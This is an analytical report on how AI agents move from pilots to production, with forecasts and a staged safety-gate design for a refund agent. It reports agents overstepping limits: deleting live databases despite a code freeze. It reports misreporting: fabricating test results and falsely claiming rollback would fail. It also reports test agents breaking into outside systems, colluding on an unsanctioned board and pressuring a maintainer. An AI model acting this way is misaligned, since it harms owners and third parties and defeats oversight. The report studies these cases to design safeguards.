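*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) suggests that a better benchmark score may not mean more finished work. It notes that earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it. That comparison can help a company decide whether to adopt an agent, but not whether to replace the agent's model.

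### What a study of live agents leaves out

Pan and colleagues studied agents that had already reached a pilot or production, so they can't show that short runs and human checks helped the agents get there. Suppose 100 teams limit their agents to ten steps, 50 don't, and a fifth of each group reaches production. Then 20 of the 30 live agents, or 67%, have the limit, which is almost exactly the share in the survey, even though the limit made no difference to any team's chances.

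The same problem affects another of their results. Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Most teams that preferred the alternative would have dropped the agent before the survey, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

The closest thing to a comparison group is the rest of the survey, which includes prototypes and research systems. These systems ran for substantially more steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that teams limit their agents more as they approach production. But people building prototypes have less reason to limit them because they have no customers to protect, and many of the prototypes were probably unfinished rather than failed.

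The sample also leans towards organisations close to the researchers, who began with teams they knew at large technology companies and recruited survey respondents through events, an online course and social media. Some of the agents were still in a pilot and may never have reached production. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed rates for all agents. Models have improved a great deal since November 2025, and some of these teams may have loosened the limits on their agents.

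### A randomised experiment at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. The experiment assigned the agent at random, which avoids the problem of studying only survivors. It ran in August 2024, so the agent is old by current standards, but it handled complaints from real customers.

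The experiment covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks, everyone worked without an AI agent. For the next 17 days, 302 of them supervised an agent that handled standard problems, while they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 continued without one. The agent's software monitored chats for signs of trouble and passed difficult ones to the worker, who could also take over at any time.

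Chats of the type the agent could handle became about 15% shorter. Customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, although customers were not significantly more likely to come back within a week with the same problem. (Wang and colleagues give the time saving as 16.8%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which overstates the percentage.)

Unexpectedly, the agent also improved chats it took no part in. Workers who had an agent switched away from their other customers less often, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the small gain offset the loss. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly and the average chat was 3% shorter. A pilot that measured only the agent's own chats would have missed this benefit.

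The agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without help. Only about 6% of all chats were of a suitable type, so it handled roughly 2% of all chats by itself. Wang and colleagues compared each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled throughout.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.86 |
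| Software passed on a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | None |
| Software passed on an annoyed customer | 9% | 50% longer | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | −0.52 |

Wang and colleagues focus on the annoyed customers, whom the software usually detected late in the chat. When workers took over these chats, they wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. The researchers suggest that the workers thought these chats were beyond saving. Pay may also have mattered, since workers earned a quality bonus for ordinary chats, but the researchers mention only payment by volume for chats the agent could handle.

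However, there were few of these customers. Multiplying each change in rating by its share of chats shows that about two-thirds of the overall drop came from chats the agent finished alone, which better handovers would not have improved. Customers in those chats were no more likely to contact Taobao again than those who had talked to a person, so the agent had apparently solved their problems about as often, but they rated it lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication, which a newer model might well improve.

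The four-way comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment's main results because the chats that went wrong weren't chosen at random. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but they couldn't match on how easily a customer loses patience. Everyone in the annoyed group did get annoyed, while the matched group includes many customers who wouldn't have, so part of the 0.93-point gap would probably have appeared with any agent, or with none. Also, only about one in six customers left a rating.

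Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers on 1 September, the day after the experiment ended. The check for repeat contacts takes seven days, so the results for the final week can't have been complete. The company may have found the earlier results sufficient, or it may have already decided to roll out the agent.

An AI agent did better at interviewing job applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment at a recruitment firm in which applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The agent's interviews were more consistent than those of human interviewers and tended to bring out more useful information. Consistency benefits a recruiter with many interviewers, who wants everyone asked the same things in much the same way,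 but it doesn't help a customer with a complaint, so success in one of these jobs is weak evidence of success in the other.

### Do agents now work alone for longer?

In 2026, some AI companies published figures on how customers use their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It measures how long each "turn" lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

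Anthropic's headline, that the agent is working autonomously for longer, is true of about one turn in a thousand. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

The median could have stayed flat even if experienced users' turns got longer, because the number of users was growing quickly and beginners give the agent less freedom. Time is also a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that spends 20 minutes waiting for a slow test isn't making many decisions.

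Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Instructions led to an average of about ten actions each, such as reading a file or running a command, and some led to more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for people who knew the subject well, compared with five for novices.

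These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions. They leave out the least supervised agents, such as one that starts on a timer every night. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a later analysis by a software company, also found that most sessions were very short. The top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 were extending the longest runs. More than 80% of long turns involved little supervision. The difference from Anthropic's 45 minutes is only weak evidence that the longest runs have grown, because the two companies measured different users in different ways.

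The longest unsupervised runs have therefore very probably become longer since 2025, but the length of typical runs had barely changed by early 2026. The published records contain little information about the second half of 2026, when much stronger models were in use.

Anthropic argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts the short turns with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. The model's 80% horizon was under half an hour, so people who need dependable work have good reason to keep tasks short, and the gap may reflect their caution more than wasted ability. Anthropic also earns more when people use its agent more.

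Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new users. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every action. Some of the difference may arise because people who had a bad experience early on are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

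Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About half were in software engineering. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer, though some of these may have been simulations. Claude classified the actions from incomplete information, so a person may have later reviewed some that it counted as unsupervised.

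### Replit's deleted database, and a lost television season

Monitoring an AI agent helps only if there is time to stop it before it does damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company network SaaStr, was building a program with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, even though Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent also produced fake data and false test results.

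The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who had believed the agent might have given up, or overwritten the data while trying to rebuild it. The Stack quotes Lemkin asking on social media how anyone could "use it in production if it ignores all orders".

The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. Replit had released its agent as a finished product, but it lacked a separation that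 the Spark team in Pan and colleagues' study had built around its own agent.

More than a year later, a similar accident seems to have happened to a Swedish television programme. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. The premiere was postponed and "hundreds of days" of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. These are press reports, so the cause is less certain than in Replit's case, where the company confirmed what had happened. If the reports are right, the agent's error was no more unusual than Replit's, but the consequences were much worse because the editors couldn't simply restore the files.

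*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes another case, in which the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Few people could have read the command, understood it and stopped the agent in that time. An experienced user who lets an agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong can correct a muddled report or bad code, but a deletion finishes before the user can see that anything is wrong.

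## What the record predicts for AI agents

About a third of the AI agent pilots that companies began in 2026 will probably reach production within three years. This estimate comes from reference-class forecasting, which takes the success rate of similar past cases (the reference class) and adjusts it for how the new case differs. People planning a project tend to start from its own details, such as a good supplier or a keen manager, and these nearly always look promising. The past success rate also accounts for projects that looked just as promising but failed.

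### Choosing a starting rate

In the earlier counts, about 10 to 30% of enterprise blockchain projects reached production within three years, and roughly 70 to 90% of ordinary IT projects became operational. An agent pilot can resemble either group, so either range can serve as the starting estimate. If a company has already budgeted for new returns software and picks an agent to do the job, it is running an ordinary IT project. A company that gives two engineers a month to find out what an agent can do is much like the companies that tried blockchain in 2017.

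Most agent projects seem to have started in the second way. In June 2025, Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called most of them early experiments "mostly driven by hype" and often misapplied. Blockchain is therefore the better reference class, and the middle of its range is 20%. AI's own record would be a closer match, but it varies too much to use. In IDC's surveys, the rate for AI proofs of concept was 12% one year and 46% the next.

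### How agents differ from blockchain

| Feature | Enterprise blockchain | AI agents | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for rivals to join | Often essential | None for most uses | Up |
| Simpler substitute | A central database | Fixed rules or an ordinary chatbot | None |
| Pace of improvement | Members have to agree on upgrades | Very fast | Up |
| Benefit to a single user | Small until others join | Immediate | Up, but overlaps with the first row |
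| Ease of checking results | Computers check entries against agreed rules | Easy for code, hard for matters of judgement | Down for most uses |
| Cost of error | Often limited by an older system running alongside | High if the agent can pay, delete or send | Down for most uses |

These effects are easier to combine if the starting rate is converted into odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Each difference then multiplies the odds by a factor, and the resulting chance stays below 100% however many factors there are.

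The biggest difference is that a company can use an agent without persuading anyone else to join. Among the supply-chain projects that Vadgama and Tasca list, 17% of those by publicly listed companies were in production, compared with 10% of those by consortia, so the companies' odds were nearly twice as good. Doubling the odds for agents seems reasonable. This also accounts for the benefit to a single user, because a system that is useful to one company is largely the same as one that needs no partners, and counting both would inflate the forecast.

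Agents have also improved quickly. In November 2025, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about half an hour. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) points out that most forecasters expected the task length at that success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models got there in April. A shop whose agent failed in the spring can try again in the autumn with a better model and reuse most of the work of connecting it to the order database. But a manager who expects a better model in six months has a reason to delay the launch, and a new model can break an agent that worked. A factor of 1.5 allows for both effects.

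Both technologies have simpler substitutes, so the substitutes don't change the odds. Verma recommends agents for work that needs decisions, conventional automation for routine steps, and assistants for looking things up, and says many projects sold as agents don't need an agent. In the invented kitchen-appliance shop, a rule that refunds anything under £20 returned within 30 days might handle a large share of requests without a language model. The agent pilot would then count as a failure even though the shop had solved its problem.

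The last two rows lower the forecast, so together they get a factor of two-thirds. Almost all the live blockchain systems in the HFS surveys ran alongside an older system, which limited the damage from errors in the new one. An agent with access to the payment system moves real money, and often nobody can check its decision without redoing the work.

Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 2, 1.5 and two-thirds gives odds of 0.5, or a 33% chance. The same factors give 18% for the bottom of the blockchain range and 46% for the top, so a fair range is about 20 to 45%. The factors are judgements, and the estimate depends heavily on the one for partners. If it were 1 instead of 2, the central estimate would fall to 20%, and if it were 3, the estimate would rise to 43%.

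As a rough check on this result, if a quarter of agent pilots are really ordinary IT projects with an 80% chance of success, and the rest have a 20% chance, the overall success rate is 35%. This check shares some assumptions with the first calculation, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Individual uses also differ widely from the average. Automated tests can reject bad code before it goes live, so for a coding agent the last factor might be 1.5 instead of two-thirds, which raises the chance to about 53%. For an agent that makes large payments without approval, the factor might be a quarter, which lowers the chance to about 16%.

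### More failures and more use at the same time

Agents could be catching on even if only a third of pilots reach production. Suppose companies start 1,000 pilots one year and 10% reach production, which makes 100 working systems. The next year they start 4,000, and 15% reach production, which makes 600. The number of new systems has grown sixfold, but the number of failed pilots has also risen, from 900 to 3,400, so a journalist could truthfully report either a boom or a wave of failures.

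Gartner's recent surveys of AI in general show something similar. Companies have been trying new uses at an accelerating rate over two years, while each use's chance of success has stayed at one in five (Gibson, 2026, *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*). Only 13% of chief information officers reported significant or transformational value. Even fewer organisations, 3%, say they have met their productivity and savings goals (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity, and savings goals*).

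Companies still plan to spend more on AI. Between January and April, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put it first in their plans, but 85% of the leaders of functions such as finance and IT intended to raise their AI spending in 2026. This can still make sense. If one of five £50,000 experiments saves £200,000 a year, it covers the £250,000 cost of all five in 15 months.

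The same survey found positive returns on 81% of AI initiatives at "high performers", which Gartner defines partly by their willingness to stop weak projects. Stopping weak projects can by itself raise that percentage if they are then left out of the count. For example, if five of a company's ten projects have positive returns and it drops four of the others, its success rate rises from 50% to 83%. A high cancellation rate may therefore be a sign of good management.

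### Gartner's two forecasts

In its best-known forecast about agents, Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate control of risks. The only survey data in the announcement came from a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% said conservatively, 8% said not at all, and the rest were waiting or unsure. The poll was about investment, so it can't show how many projects companies had cancelled or would cancel.

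The forecast also doesn't specify which projects count. Suppose 1,000 projects existed in June 2025 and companies cancel 500 of them by the deadline. Meanwhile they start another 4,000 and cancel only 800 of those, partly because the newer projects have had less time to fail. The forecast is then right if it covers only the original projects, since 50% were canceled, but wrong if it covers all 5,000, since the rate falls to 26%.

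DIGITAL X (2026), a Japanese business-technology site, reports that a Gartner analyst repeated the number, with the same three reasons, at a Gartner Japan conference on 26 August 2026. The analyst added that suppliers are moving from fixed fees to charges based on use, which can make an agent unexpectedly expensive. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, covers a report that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects. That figure is a share of firms, not of projects, and covers AI of every kind, so it does not confirm Gartner's number.

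The forecast has a year left to run. It looks more likely than not to come true for the projects that existed in 2025, since a one-third conversion rate leaves two-thirds to stall or be cancelled. Even if it does, that would be weak evidence against agents, because most of those projects were early experiments.

In its other forecast, made that August, Gartner (2025) expected 40% of enterprise applications to include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. Later in the same announcement, the figure is "up to 40%", which would be true even if the share barely rose. Two months earlier, Gartner had predicted that 33% of enterprise software would include agentic AI by 2028. The new forecast was higher and two years sooner, and Gartner didn't explain the change in the announcement. The two forecasts may use different definitions.

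The deadline is less than four weeks away, and the result depends on what counts as an agent. Gartner warns of "agentwashing", suppliers describing simpler assistants as agents. If every such product counts, the share may well have passed 40%. A stricter test would require a list of enterprise applications and a way to examine each one, and the announcement includes neither.

The number of applications that include an agent is a poor measure of how much agents are used. A company may own ten programs, four of which have an agent that nobody has switched on. Gartner (2026) argued in July that agents increasingly work across several systems, so people have less need to open the individual applications. A shop could therefore also depend on an agent every day even if none of its older programs contained one.

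Surveys of organisations are a better guide to current adoption. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, and 75% said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations in the firm's survey of technology executives for 2026 had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It describes most deployments as narrow in scope.

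### Do organisations set the pace?

Some researchers expect agents to spread slowly however capable they become. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Two of them made a related case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

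Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cuts the search to one year, patients get the drug after nine years instead of 12. Even if the search were instant, they would still wait eight years. Kapoor and colleagues think testing time can be reduced, and they want research into how to do it, for example by running some of the tests on computers.

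A shop has bottlenecks too. An agent can decide on a refund in seconds, but if someone in the warehouse has to inspect the kettle first, the customer may still wait a week. To get more from the agent, the shop has to change how the warehouse works, and few companies have started making such changes. In another Gartner survey, 4% of technology leaders had plans in place to redesign jobs for people working with agents (Torres, 2026, *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift*).

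Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first of their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by agents. They have just founded an organisation to study such bottlenecks, which gives them an interest in showing that these are important. But Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, and its results support the same conclusion.

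### Forecasters expected too little

Todd checked 18 months of forecasts and reached a different conclusion. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

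Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had solved 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

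Forecasts about the use of AI were closer. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on the economy or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

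Scenarios written by people who expected very fast progress have a mixed record. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a rapid path to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario's figure for company earnings was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

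Bold predictions about jobs have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 well-known predictions and had settled five of them by August. The one that came true was about a capability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four that failed were about jobs: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, was about capability. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

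These records suggest that forecasters have underestimated what AI can do but predicted fairly accurately how much people use it. Todd's review relies on only a few panels, so the pattern could change.

### Shorter diffusion times

Technologies also spread faster than they used to. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* used data on products such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens in American homes. On the trend line, the time a technology took to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If the trend is extended to 2022, a new technology would take eight years to reach 10% of people and ten and a half to reach 30%. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six months more to reach 30%.

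This is good evidence that people can take up AI very quickly, but weaker evidence about agents in companies. Epoch AI fitted the trend only to technologies that reached 70% of homes, so the trend can help estimate how fast a successful technology spreads but not whether a new one will succeed. Using AI weekly is also a smaller commitment for a person than buying an appliance is for a household, and in April 2025 about 95% of ChatGPT's users were on the free version.

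More importantly, people can open a chatbot without anyone's permission, but an agent that issues refunds needs a connection to the payment system, a budget and someone who will answer for its mistakes. Epoch AI also cites data from the corporate card company Ramp, which suggested in 2025 that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI. Simply extending the curve gives about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI cautions that Ramp's customers may be early adopters, and a business that pays for five chatbot subscriptions counts the same as one that runs its call centre on agents.

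### Does fast growth refute slow deployment?

Revenue of $100 billion a year shows that companies and consumers are more than curious about AI, but it doesn't show how widely agents are in production, because sales can grow without any new customers. Suppose 100 companies each spend £10,000 a year on agents, or £1 million in total. If software teams at five of them increase their companies' spending twentyfold, the total rises to £1.95 million, although the other 95 companies have changed nothing. Revenue also comes from pilots and from people who use chatbots at home.

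Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve faster than organisations can use it, so growing capability doesn't refute their view either. The combination of 94% on FrontierMath and 5.7% of work tasks fits it well. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that AI will need several decades to spread because electricity did.

Almost any delay can seem to confirm the bottleneck view, so it should at least rule something out. If most large companies let agents do irreversible work within a year of the agents becoming reliable enough, then organisations are not what limits the speed of adoption. The fast view needs a similar test. Todd has forecast that AI will assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027. If that means the end of 2027, the share has to grow by about 45% a year from 5.7%. If it is still below 8% by then, after two more years of better models, that would be strong evidence for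 bottlenecks.

The two sides disagree most about whether better AI will remove the bottlenecks. Agents might do much of the work of deployment, such as connecting old software, cleaning up records and writing tests. If they do, deployment could speed up suddenly. But people would still have to grant an agent access to the payroll system and accept liability for a wrong payment, and managers would still have to negotiate new job descriptions with current staff. Technical bottlenecks will therefore probably shrink first, and uses with few other bottlenecks will go live first.

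### Which uses will come first

AI agents should reach production early where one manager owns the whole process, someone can check the output quickly, and mistakes are easy to undo. Software development meets all three conditions, because a single team usually owns the code, automated tests catch many errors, and engineers can restore an earlier version, provided that the agent has no access to live data. Agents that diagnose computer faults without changing anything should come next, along with agents that prepare documents or replies for an employee to approve. Small refunds can follow, because a shop can cap its losses even though it can't easily take the money back. Large payments, payroll changes and work that crosses several companies should come last.

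Gartner's 2026 survey of function leaders only partly supports this order. Writing and reorganising code was the only IT use in the top three both for how often leaders pursued it and for how often they reported positive returns. But 23% reported positive returns from it, compared with 40% for managing the cost of IT equipment and software, a less obvious candidate. Automating the IT help desk was also among the most popular uses, but it was not in the top three for returns.

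Gartner (2026) also made a testable prediction in May that by 2027 more than 65% of engineering teams using coding agents would treat the integrated development environment, the program in which engineers usually write code, as optional. The prediction covers only teams that use coding agents, so it could come true even if no more teams adopt them.

The following predictions are about how agents will spread as well as how often pilots succeed. The probabilities are judgements.

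| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Result that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 20 and 45% of agent pilots begun in 2026 reach production | End of 2029 | 65% | A study that follows at least 200 such pilots finds a rate outside the range |
| More organisations have agents in production in software development than in any other function | End of 2027 | 90% | A large survey across industries puts another function first |
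| Pilots in which agents only read data, or a person approves their output, reach production at least twice as often as pilots of agents that make payments alone | End of 2028 | 75% | The first rate is less than double the second |
| Fewer than a quarter of large companies let an agent make payments above $1,000 without a person approving each one | End of 2027 | 80% | A representative survey finds a quarter or more |
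| At least 35% of organisations in Gartner's survey of technology executives have deployed agents, but not the 60% that expected to | The 2028 edition | 70% | The figure is below 35%, or 60% or higher |
| Fewer than one in ten organisations with live agents have one that can change another company's records | End of 2028 | 65% | A survey finds one in ten or more |

The third prediction is the best test of the reasoning behind the list. If agents that make payments on their own go live nearly as often as the others, the penalties for hard-to-check work and costly errors were too large, and the forecast for agents as a whole should rise. The last prediction tests the comparison with blockchain. Agents from different companies may learn to deal with one another through ordinary emails and order forms, with no shared system to join. The need for partners, which held back many blockchain ledgers,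 would then hardly slow agents down, even in work between companies.

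## Safety gates between experiment and rollout

A gate is a decision point at which a system gets wider use only if it meets criteria written in advance. An AI agent needs two kinds of gate because it can easily pass one and fail the other. At a business gate, managers decide whether the agent is worth its cost. At a safety gate, they decide whether the harm it could do has an acceptable limit.

### Profitable agents and safe agents

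In the invented kitchen-appliance shop, the refund agent saves clerks 5.8 minutes on each of 2,000 daily requests once they check only one in ten. At £15 an hour, that saves about £2,900 a day. Suppose the agent also sends a customer somebody else's name and address once every two and a half days, on average. If the shop pays £200 in compensation each time, the leaks cost it £80 a day, and the agent easily passes the business gate. But one of those addresses may belong to a woman hiding from a violent former partner. The £80 average doesn't reflect what could happen to her, and she gets no share of the savings.

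Conversely, an agent that only drafts replies can do little damage because it can't make payments or send anything. But if clerks rewrite most of its drafts, the shop gains nothing.

Averages are often good enough for the business decision, but they can hide the rare, severe cases that matter at a safety gate. The two decisions also need different people, because a manager who has promised savings is badly placed to judge safety risks such as leaks. In Canada, the executives who had to deliver the Phoenix payroll system on budget cancelled its pilot.

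Harm depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how bad each mistake can be, and engineers can often limit the severity directly. If the payment program refuses any refund above £50, an agent that handles 100 requests a day can't pay out more than £5,000 a day, even if every decision is wrong. The limit has to be in the payment program because an agent may ignore an instruction, as Replit's did during the code freeze. The harm from a leaked address can't be capped this way, so the shop needs evidence that leaks almost never happen.

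### Five stages for a refund agent

The sequence below gives the agent more freedom in five steps. The thresholds are invented for the shop, and a bank or hospital would want stricter ones. A "serious breach" means the agent pays the wrong person, reveals personal data or acts outside its permissions.

| Stage | Conditions for entry | Evidence to collect | Who decides on entry | What sends the agent back |
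|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Engineers have tried to reach outside systems from inside the test, and failed | Results on 300 varied past requests, including failing tools and full load | Head of IT security | Any contact with an outside system stops the test |
| Shadow running | No serious breach in the 300 requests | The agent's decisions beside the clerks' on 15,000 live requests | Heads of IT security and customer service | A serious breach, or a result that nobody can explain |
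| Action with human approval | No serious breach in shadow running, and under 5% of decisions wrong | What the agent proposed before clerks corrected it, and how many planted mistakes they catch | Head of customer service, with a veto for the risk officer | A proposed serious breach, or clerks who miss over a tenth of planted mistakes |
| Limited exposure | Under 2% of proposals wrong, a working payment cap and a rehearsed shutdown | Random checks, complaints and money wrongly paid | Risk officer, who has no stake in the savings | One serious breach, or over 2% of refunds wrong |
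| Wider use | Three months without a serious breach, including a busy period | The same checks on a smaller sample, and a fresh decision every year | Chief executive, with a veto for the risk officer | A serious breach, a new model or a new tool |

The isolated test includes full load because the Australian exchange left its speed and recovery tests until late, when problems were expensive to fix.

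In shadow running, the agent receives live requests and records what it would do, while clerks deal with the customers as before. The shop can test the agent on 15,000 real requests in seven and a half days without risking a wrong refund. But the customer sees only the clerk's replies. If the agent would have asked for a photograph and the clerk didn't, the rest of the conversation doesn't show how the agent would have handled it. Shadow running is therefore better for testing single decisions than long exchanges.

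Once clerks start approving the agent's proposals, how well they check them matters too. Someone who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row may stop reading them closely. The shop can test for this by slipping in, say, 100 refunds it knows are wrong, with the payments blocked. If the clerks approve 30 of them, their approval isn't much of a safeguard.

In limited exposure, the agent acts alone on 5% of requests, or 100 a day. The shop should choose these at random, because a team that picks suitable customers will get flattering results, as Opower did from its first utilities. The shop should also keep its clerks, because it can't return to the old way of handling refunds if it lets most of them go when the agent starts work. Canada had this problem after it cut its pay advisers.

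Going back a stage should be easier than going forward. Any clerk on shift should be able to stop the agent, but only the risk officer should be able to restart it. When the model changes, the agent should return to shadow running, because a new model can fail on requests the old one handled well.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues that control of the most capable models should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. It accepts that tests before release are still necessary.

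### Experiments need a gate too

An agent can do harm before its pilot begins. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. These agents had no customers yet, so safety gates that began with the pilot would have come too late to prevent the attack.

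Other organisations had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to others. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed the fourth at first because the search had left out some tests that also had internet access.

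The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its test to the internet. In nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and concludes that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

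AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had met these conditions and could resume most of its work.

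All these tests involved hacking, and Anthropic and AISI had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards, so a refund agent is much less dangerous. The shop's engineers can probably do what's needed in an afternoon by filling the test database with invented customers, replacing the payment system with a dummy, and trying to send an email from inside the test. If the email arrives, the test isn't isolated, even if the supplier's diagram shows that it is.

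### Lessons from drug trials and software releases

Drug companies already test in stages. In phase 1, researchers give a new drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to study its safety and find a dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it, and monitoring continues after approval. Even a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

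An agent's owner can copy drug trials by increasing exposure gradually, writing the criteria before the results are in, and having outsiders make the decision. But a drug is the same chemical in phase 3 as in the pharmacy, while an agent may get a new model, new instructions and a new tool within a few months. An approval based on last year's tests may then apply to a system that no longer exists. Drugs also act on each patient separately, whereas agents can share information and plan an attack together, as the agents in OpenAI's test did.

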